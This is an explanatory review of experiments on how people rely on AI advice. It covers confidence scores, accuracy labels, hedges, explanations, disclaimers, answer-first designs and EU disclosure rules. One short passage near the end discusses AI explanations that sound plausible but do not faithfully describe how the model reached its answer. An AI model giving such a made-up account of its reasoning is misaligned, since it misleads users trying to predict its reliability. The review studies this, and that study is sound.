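A score is calibrated if 64 percent of the outputs marked "64 percent" are right, and likewise for every other value. The inflated scores are not calibrated, but they still separate the better half of the outputs from the worse half. With feedback, Maria could learn to discount them, as people did with an overconfident AI in an experiment by Li and Steyvers. They point out that designers could tolerate more miscalibration if users can correct for it. Nobody can correct random scores, so Maria would do better to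 ignore them. Calibration alone isn't enough, because an interface that shows "80 percent" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated but only repeats the average.

Even correct scores may be useless to Maria. Suppose that, instead of being equally good at both halves, she is right 80 percent of the time where the AI's score is 96 and 60 percent of the time where it is 64. She still averages 70 percent, but the AI is more accurate than she is on both halves. She should therefore accept all of its advice, which gets her 80 percent right with or without the scores.

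### A claimed accuracy and a record of 20 cases

The experiments from 2019 to 2022 predate chatbots and used simple classifiers. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) gave 1,994 people 40 cases of the speed-dating task that Lu and Yin later used. After each first answer, participants saw the model's prediction and could switch to it. The researchers told some groups that the model had been right 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of the time on earlier data, and told others nothing. Everyone saw the same predictions. Halfway through, participants learned their own score and that the model had been right on 80 percent of the first 20 cases.

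Before this feedback, people who had been told the model was 90 or 95 percent accurate switched to its answer more often than people who had been told a lower figure or none. The stated accuracy explained about 6 percent of the variation in how often people switched before the feedback, and about 1 percent after it. A bonus of 10 cents for each right answer made no detectable difference.

In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model's claimed accuracy was either 60 or 90 percent. The claim no longer had a detectable effect once people learned that the model had been right on only 55 percent of the first 20 cases. If the model had been right on all 20, people who had heard the higher claim still switched to the model's answer more often. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used claims of 50 and 90 percent. With this wider gap, the claim had an effect even after a poor record, though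 the record also had an effect.

Yin and colleagues warn that a few cases may be a poor guide to a model's average accuracy, which is a good reason to ignore small gaps between stated and observed accuracy. A model that is right 90 percent of the time will get 16 or fewer of 20 cases right about 13 percent of the time, so a record of 80 percent is only weak evidence against a claim of 90 percent. But the same model will get 11 or fewer right in less than one in 10,000 sets of 20. Someone who sees a 55 percent record should conclude that the claim doesn't hold for her cases, perhaps because the developer tested the model on a different kind of data.

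In all ten groups of the first experiment, people agreed with the model more often after the feedback, even if they had expected 95 percent accuracy and then learned that it was 80 percent. The opposite happened in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. One likely reason is that participants compared the model with themselves, and only 68 of the 1,994 had done at least as well. They also received a single summary score without learning which predictions were wrong, whereas participants in the forecasting experiments saw each error.

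### Accuracy labels for choosing a system

Average accuracy is most useful to someone choosing between systems. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 people 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, 15 percent. Three, six or nine of the ten were lemons, depending on the group. The ten systems changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it. Participants always learned whether the answer was right.

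Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy in tests, which was high for every good system and a third of the lemons. The researchers assumed people would be right about 55 percent of the time on their own. The table shows how often a delegated answer should be right, given these figures.

| Lemons among the ten | System picked at random | System with a high accuracy label |
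|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

The labels had no detectable effect on how often people delegated, whatever the number of lemons, although with six lemons they should have persuaded people to delegate instead of answering themselves. But people who delegated chose better systems when they had the labels. The labels added about 1.2 right answers in every ten decisions with three lemons and 0.8 with six. With nine lemons, the gain was about 0.3 and could have been due to chance.

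People also adjusted too little to the number of lemons. Across the groups with and without labels, they delegated 60 percent of decisions with three lemons, 48 percent with six and 33 percent with nine. With nine lemons, even a system with a high accuracy label would be right only a third of the time.

Another 30 people, who faced nine poor systems and one good one, also saw a rating of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the good one. That system was right 90 percent of the time, but they delegated only 58 percent of their decisions. They got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than if they had delegated every decision to it. Erlei and colleagues suggest that these people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

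### When accuracy and confidence appear together

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and added a confidence score to every prediction. The claimed accuracy was 60 or 90 percent, and the model's record on the first 20 cases was 55 or 95 percent. Some people saw only confidence scores between 50 and 80 percent, and others only scores between 80 and 100 percent. The table gives the effect, in Cohen's d, of the higher level of each of these three factors on the last 20 cases, after people had learned the model's record. A dash means the researchers found no effect.

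| Higher level of | Belief that the prediction is right | Switching to the model's answer | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.56 | – | – |
| Claimed accuracy | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Record on 20 cases | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Higher confidence scores made people say that a prediction was more likely to be right, but did not make them follow it more often. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that the scores acted as an anchor, because participants reported their beliefs on the same 0 to 1 scale. The researchers also worry that people rely too heavily on a record of 20 cases. But participants in this experiment had good reason to rely on it, since the gap between a claimed accuracy of 90 percent and an observed accuracy of 55 percent is far too large to be due to chance.

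The experiment is a weak test of whether confidence scores help people decide which predictions to trust. Each person saw only high scores or only low ones, so the results don't show whether someone would follow a 95 percent prediction more readily than a 55 percent one from the same model. For three of the four models, the link between score and correctness was also too weak to distinguish from chance over the 40 cases, so people probably lost little by ignoring those scores.

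### Better-calibrated reliance without better answers

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested predictions from one model that had a mix of high and low confidence scores. Their 72 participants used facts such as age and occupation to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. After each prediction, they chose between their own answer and the model's. Half of them saw the model's confidence score, such as "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores were accurate.

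Without confidence scores, people chose the model's prediction about equally often whatever its confidence. Showing the scores led people to choose it much more often when the model's confidence was above 80 percent, and apparently a little less often when it was below 60 percent. This happened even in groups that had to delegate without seeing the model's prediction. The scores made people's reliance better calibrated, but their final answers were no more accurate.

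This happened for the same reason that correct scores didn't help Maria. Participants were right 65 percent of the time and the model 75 percent, and the model was more accurate than they were at every level of confidence. When the model's confidence was low, people's own answers were no better. When its confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so they could rarely gain by switching to its answer.

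Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by training a model without the most informative fact, marital status, and telling them that only they could see it. But leaving it out lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary cases only from 84 to 83 percent, so seeing it can't have been much of an advantage. With nine people in each of the eight groups, the experiment could also have missed a modest gain. Scores might still help people who know things the AI does not, such as a nurse who has spoken to the patient.

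### What language models know and what users can tell

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, but chatbot users normally see only its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about accuracy users lose as a result. They showed 301 people questions with a model's answers, usually with an explanation but without the probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

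The researchers compared right and wrong answers in pairs. The model's own probability was higher for the right answer in 75 to 78 percent of pairs, depending on the model. People who read the model's ordinary explanations gave the right answer a higher estimate in only 59 to 60 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. The probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

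A second experiment varied the length of the text and whether the model wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words, a short one 34, and a bare statement of the answer about nine. People had more confidence in longer explanations but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, they had more confidence in the right one in 54 percent of pairs with long explanations and 57 percent with bare statements, a difference that could easily be chance.

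People had less confidence in answers that began with a hedge. To estimate the effect of wording that reflects the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues analyzed only the cases in which the two happened to match. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But nobody in the experiment used a model whose wording reliably matched its confidence, and people who had learned to rely on such wording might respond more strongly.

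As in the income experiment, better judgments did not produce better answers. Participants chose the AI's answer 82 percent of the time on the multiple-choice questions. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the AI on the same questions. With four options, someone who can only guess does better to keep the AI's answer as long as its chance of being right is above 25 percent, because the remaining chance is split among the other three. A warning is more useful to someone who can look the answer up, ask a colleague or leave the question open.

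The models in this study are long out of date, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often people overrate current models. The effect of length is more likely to persist, since it depends on how people read.

### Where the hedges fall

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested hedges that appeared only on wrong answers. The experiment used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and the AI tries to pick it from a set of 24. The person cannot see which piece the AI has picked. The 210 participants took the describer's place and said whether they would accept each pick or do something else, such as undo it or ask the AI to check. Only 36 percent of the picks were right. The last column of the table combines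 this figure with the acceptance rates to count right picks accepted and wrong picks not accepted.

| What participants saw | Right picks accepted | Wrong picks accepted | Good decisions per 100 picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 42 |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56 |
| The same, with hedges on wrong picks only | 74% | 36% | 67 |
| The same, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54 |
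| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68 |

Well-placed hedges helped about as much as seeing the board. But the researchers placed them on about half of the wrong picks by using the answer key, which a real product wouldn't have. The practical version added a hedge whenever the AI's stated uncertainty passed a threshold. Of its 42 hedges, 29 (69 percent) fell on wrong picks. Since 64 percent of all picks were wrong, hedges placed at random would have fallen on wrong picks almost as often. A hedge on a right pick lowered acceptance from 87 percent to 49 percent.

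Poelitz and colleagues say that such hedges can do more harm than good. The evidence for harm is weak, because people who saw the hedges and people who saw only the precise descriptions did not differ significantly in their ability to tell right picks from wrong ones. But there is no sign that the hedges helped, either.

A larger set of 554 picks by GPT-4.1 shows that improving calibration does not necessarily make errors easier to find. The model assigned its picks an average probability of 97 percent, but only 53 percent of them were right. When the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, its answers for the pieces it had picked averaged 55 percent, close to their actual accuracy. But when a right pick was compared with a wrong one, each measure was higher for the right pick only about 65 percent of the time. On the harder picks that participants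 judged, the second measure distinguished right picks from wrong ones no better than chance.

Newer models had a similar problem. When the researchers added look-alike pieces, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 all made many more mistakes, but their stated uncertainty barely rose. They usually settled on one look-alike about as firmly as they would have settled on the right piece. A hedge based on the model's own uncertainty would give users little warning of this kind of error.

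Later papers disagree about whether hedging made people more accurate in an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024). Poelitz and colleagues say that phrases such as "I'm not sure" led people to accept fewer answers but did not improve their accuracy. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites the experiment as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve accuracy. The original abstract supports the second reading, since it reports that first-person hedges made people more accurate.

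Displays of uncertainty can also discourage people from checking elsewhere. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ratings for a whole answer, ratings for the separate relations within it, and marks on individual words. Both kinds of rating made people less confident in their own final answers. People who saw ratings for separate relations also clicked fewer links and searched the web less, although they didn't agree with the AI more often. They may have treated the ratings as a substitute for checking, which is safe only if the ratings flag the errors people would have found by searching.

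### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets disclosure duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring and for assessing people's credit. Article 13 requires providers to give organizations that use such a system instructions stating its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much. Neither article requires a confidence score for each output.

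The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A particular system's compliance date may therefore differ from the one in the original text.

An accuracy figure of the kind Article 13 requires can help an organization choose a system, just as the labels helped people avoid lemons. But some lemons had high accuracy in tests, so a true figure can mislead if the test cases differ from the ones the system will face. Erlei and colleagues suggest that simple, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than complex, fully detailed ones, but their results give little support for this. They directly compared partial and full disclosure only among people facing nine lemons. In that group,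 the accuracy label alone added about 0.3 correct answers out of ten, while the label and the training-data rating together added about three.

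## Interface experiments: explanations, warnings and answering first

An interface can warn users about errors, explain each answer or make users think before they see it. In most experiments, these measures change how often people follow the AI more than they improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations work best when users can quickly check them against something in front of them. Warnings and prompts to think first can reduce overreliance, but people often reject more good advice too, so the value of these two measures depends on how often the AI is wrong.

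### A disclaimer, highlighted words and a missing answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three such measures on 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many beans were in two photographed jars. They first answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. About half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

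One group saw plain advice, with reasons and a recommended answer. A second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer asking them to verify it. For a third, the researchers highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability, in red if it was below about 37 percent and in pink if it was between about 37 and 61 percent. The fourth group saw reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it. The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from the person's first answer. The last column assumes that half of the advice was right and half was wrong.

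| Version of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Good decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 55 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 64 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 57 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 61 |

Highlighting and implied answers clearly reduced overreliance. They also seemed to make people reject more right advice, though those differences could be due to chance. If these estimates are accurate, highlighting made people reject 14 more of every 100 pieces of right advice and 18 more of every 100 pieces of wrong advice. It would therefore improve decisions only if the AI were wrong in at least 44 percent of disagreements. For implied answers, the figure is about 30 percent.

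Only the disclaimer significantly improved discrimination, which Bo and colleagues define as the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence, because they made 12 such comparisons and the disclaimer did not have this benefit with the jars. The same sentence appeared under every answer, so it could not show which answers were wrong. At best it made people read more carefully, and the researchers warn that users may learn to ignore it.

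None of the measures significantly changed how many logic questions people got right in the end. One reason is that people's first answers were right only 36 percent of the time, so someone who rejected wrong advice often kept a wrong answer of their own.

In the jar task, people whose advice only implied an answer had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. The share who moved towards good advice at all fell from 91 to 67 percent, and the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85 to 57 percent. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer. Many seem to have decided the calculation was not worth doing. Participants rated all three measures as less helpful than plain advice.

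Other tests of general warnings have also had discouraging results. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review experiments on how people handle false output and find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, drawing people's attention to sources made them more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the particular falsehoods they read.

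### When an explanation is worth checking

Suppose an AI tells a tenant that she may end her lease early. Reading the whole lease would take her 20 minutes. The AI is wrong about such things one time in ten, and catching an error would save her an hour. Checking would save her six minutes on average, which is less than the 20 it takes, so she should not read the lease. If the AI cites clause 14, she can check in one minute and should do so. If it instead explains that leases of this kind usually allow early exit, checking still takes 20 minutes, so she has no more reason to do it. The explanation may also make her more willing to accept the answer.

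*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task.

Two papers show how much the task matters. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used visual puzzles and LSAT questions, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether used cars were overpriced. The table shows how often people answered correctly with and without an explanation of the AI's answer.

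| Task | What people could check the explanation against | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | The puzzle, mostly by solving it | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Used-car prices | The car's details, but not the going price | 62.5% | 65.4% |
| Logic questions | The passage in the question | 48.5% | 72.5% |

In the first puzzle experiment, 27 people tried to find the missing part of a pattern in up to 16 puzzles. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the model. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 percent but left their confidence almost unchanged. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 but did not raise their accuracy. Cohen and colleagues had no group that looked again without an explanation, so some of that increase in confidence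 may have come from having another look.

They then gave 100 people, in five groups of 20, ten puzzles each, and the AI was right on six of the ten. Among the groups that had the AI's help, those shown an explanation, a heat map or a list of probabilities did not do significantly better than those shown only the answer. People who saw written explanations corrected only 16 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 38 percent for those who saw probabilities, but the groups were small and this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.055 across all the groups).

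Written explanations were far more useful for the logic questions. This experiment had 80 participants, again in groups of 20 with an AI that was right 60 percent of the time. Explanations from ChatGPT-5 raised the share of right answers that people accepted from 63 to 89 percent, and the share of errors they corrected from 28 to 48 percent. About two-thirds of the 24-point gain in accuracy came from accepting more right answers. Still, this is one of the few cases in which people got better at both accepting right answers and correcting errors.

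A reader can compare an argument about a passage with the passage itself, which probably explains much of the difference between the two tasks. That can't be the only reason, because human experts' explanations for the same kind of question raised accuracy only to 55.5 percent. The language model may have written more clearly than the experts, or described the flaws in its own wrong answers more explicitly. With 20 people in each group, the size of the gain is also uncertain.

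Mishra and colleagues tested a larger sample of 240 people, who each judged 16 cars with advice that was right 75 percent of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent but did not clearly change rejection of wrong advice, which went from 40.0 to 37.7 percent. Confirming that a car has a worn seat or high mileage does not tell a buyer whether the price is fair. The explanations improved accuracy because people had been rejecting too much good advice. Even the best group was right only 67 percent of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all the advice.

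The researchers also showed some people two separate AI assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. These people accepted right advice 5 points more often and rejected wrong advice 6 points less often. Their accuracy was still about 2 points higher because most of the advice was right, though that gain could be due to chance. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same changes would have lowered accuracy slightly.

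People followed the advice more when they could see that the two assessments agreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not make the advice more reliable, but the participants could not have known this. Outside the experiment, relying more on advice when assessments agree would often be sensible, because two assessments based on different information rarely agree by chance.

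### Evidence that people can open

Putting the evidence beside an AI's answer can make the answer easier to check. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people review an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two documents the AI had used, and then chose whether to use its verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

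The type of explanation made no detectable difference to reliance. Overall, people used 73 percent of the right verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones, a gap of 37 points. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, the gap was 10 points for plain advice on logic questions, but the two tasks differ too much for a close comparison. People could also ask for more research without penalty, whereas in a newsroom someone would have had to spend time on the 27 percent of right verdicts that were sent back.

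Only three of the 208 people never opened a document. But 83 percent of those without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two groups that had one. People seem to have used explanations partly in place of reading. This did not measurably increase overreliance, perhaps because most still read enough to notice a mismatch. Warren and colleagues did not include a group without access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped.

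People check far less when the evidence is on another website. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which participants clicked on a source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. Even so, answers with sources led to less overreliance. The 2025 paper also reports a study of 16 people who answered questions with ChatGPT. In 11 cases, someone reached the right answer although ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those the person had checked sources. One participant discovered this way that ChatGPT's answer was based on the wrong size for a Go board. In four other cases, people looked at sources and still accepted a wrong answer.

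*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations in trivia matches between teams of experienced players. It covers 23 players, 16 AI agents and 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer. Each team agreed on its own answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43 percent of the time and their final answers 82 percent.

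Teams switched appropriately 12 percent more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. The players had just heard those clues, so they could check the citation in seconds. But the researchers did not assign explanations at random, and an AI may cite clues mainly on questions it understands. When teams revised their answers, they relied on an explanation in only 4 percent of cases and on agreement between AIs in 55 percent. Players were also drawn to explanations with quotations, although quotations were not among the six best signs that an answer was right.

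An explanation can also sound right without describing how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls such an explanation plausible but not faithful. Faithfulness may not matter for checking a single answer. If clause 14 does allow the tenant to leave, the answer is right however the AI arrived at it. Faithfulness matters more when a user wants to predict how the AI will do on other questions, because a made-up account of its reasoning would mislead her.

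### Answering before seeing the advice

Researchers also try to make people think by interrupting them with designs called cognitive forcing functions. The best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), analysed the choices of 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Depending on the forcing design, people had to answer first, click to see the advice or wait 30 seconds for it. In two ordinary designs, they saw the advice and an explanation immediately.

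When the AI was wrong, people in the ordinary designs picked its ingredient 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent in the forcing designs. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8 percent in the ordinary designs to 27 percent in the forcing designs, well below the 49 percent among people who had no AI. These figures pool the three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly, so there is no separate estimate for answering first.

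Across all questions, the forcing designs brought no clear gain. People found the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with them and 56 percent with the ordinary designs. Since three-quarters of the advice was right, these averages imply that people's success when the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 percent. If the same rates held with an AI that was right 95 percent of the time, then in every 100 questions forcing would add about one right answer where the AI was wrong and lose nearly five where it was right. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate, but even a much smaller loss would outweigh the benefit with such an accurate AI.

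Answering first also takes time. Suppose it adds two minutes per question and, as in this experiment, prevents people from following 16 of every 100 wrong suggestions. If the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, 100 questions would take an extra 200 minutes and people would follow four fewer wrong suggestions, which is 50 minutes for each one avoided. If the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, avoiding one would take more than four hours. Spending that long could be reasonable for a diagnosis but hardly for an email. Buçinca and colleagues suggest interrupting people only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, which requires a usable sign that an output is doubtful.

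They also found that forcing was more helpful to people who enjoy mental effort than to people who do not, but the evidence for this is mixed. When the advice was wrong, both groups became much better at finding the ingredient, by 21 points for people who enjoy mental effort and 17 for the others. Only those who enjoy mental effort clearly improved at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

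People who answer first can still follow wrong advice. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, everyone answered first, and those given plain advice followed 56 percent of the wrong advice on logic questions. Answering first can also make people keep their own wrong answers. In the trivia matches, when one of the two AIs repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer from the other AI 64.5 percent of the time. But people who have written down their own answers can see when the AI disagrees with them, and without outcome feedback that is much of the evidence they have about its accuracy.

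Later tests of forcing have had varied results. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had more success with a narrower prompt in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Before judging the draft, some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both.

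The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Asking both questions did not work better. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a company that chose between the prompts by asking its users would probably have picked the less effective one.

### Telling users where the AI tends to fail

A more specific warning names the kinds of cases the AI handles badly. Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people, who spotted fake hotel reviews, labelled satellite images or identified birds. Each person judged 30 items. The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on two of the five items in one weak group and one of the five in another. For reviews, the weak groups were very short texts and texts with more than three exclamation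 marks. On those ten items, some participants saw a note giving the AI's accuracy for that type of item.

People with the notes were more accurate than people with no AI on reviews (by 6 to 22 points) and birds (by 0 to 16 points). There was no significant difference on satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90 percent of the time. People with the notes were not significantly more accurate in any task than people who had the AI without them, but with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a useful gain. Blanchard and colleagues say the notes improved reliance in all three tasks, but these accuracy results are not enough to establish that.

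Participants could have used the notes far better. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right about only 20 percent of a certain type, reversing its answer gives the right one 80 percent of the time. Accepting the AI's answer on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversing it on the other ten would get 26 of 30 right, or 87 percent. Accepting every answer would get 73 percent, and even participants with notes averaged less than that. They may not have seen that they could reverse the answer, or they may have doubted the figures.

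Such notes take less time than a general disclaimer, because they appear only where the AI is weak. Users are also less likely to reject good advice, since they can keep accepting answers that have no note. Cabrera and colleagues found that people with the notes relied on the AI more in every task. This added reliance is safe only if the developer has found the important weaknesses, because users may assume that an answer without a note is sound.

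The AI was also unusually inaccurate on the weak groups in this experiment. When an AI is only somewhat less accurate than usual, a note may not improve decisions, because the user may be even less accurate, as in the income experiment with confidence scores.

A user would take much longer to learn the same facts from experience. Suppose she expects the AI to be right on 90 percent of reviews with many exclamation marks, and gives that belief the weight of ten past outcomes. If she then sees five such reviews, is shown the correct answer to each, and finds that the AI got four wrong, she should still expect it to be right on two-thirds of them. She would learn from a note at once that the figure is 20 percent, as long as the developer measures it again whenever the model changes.
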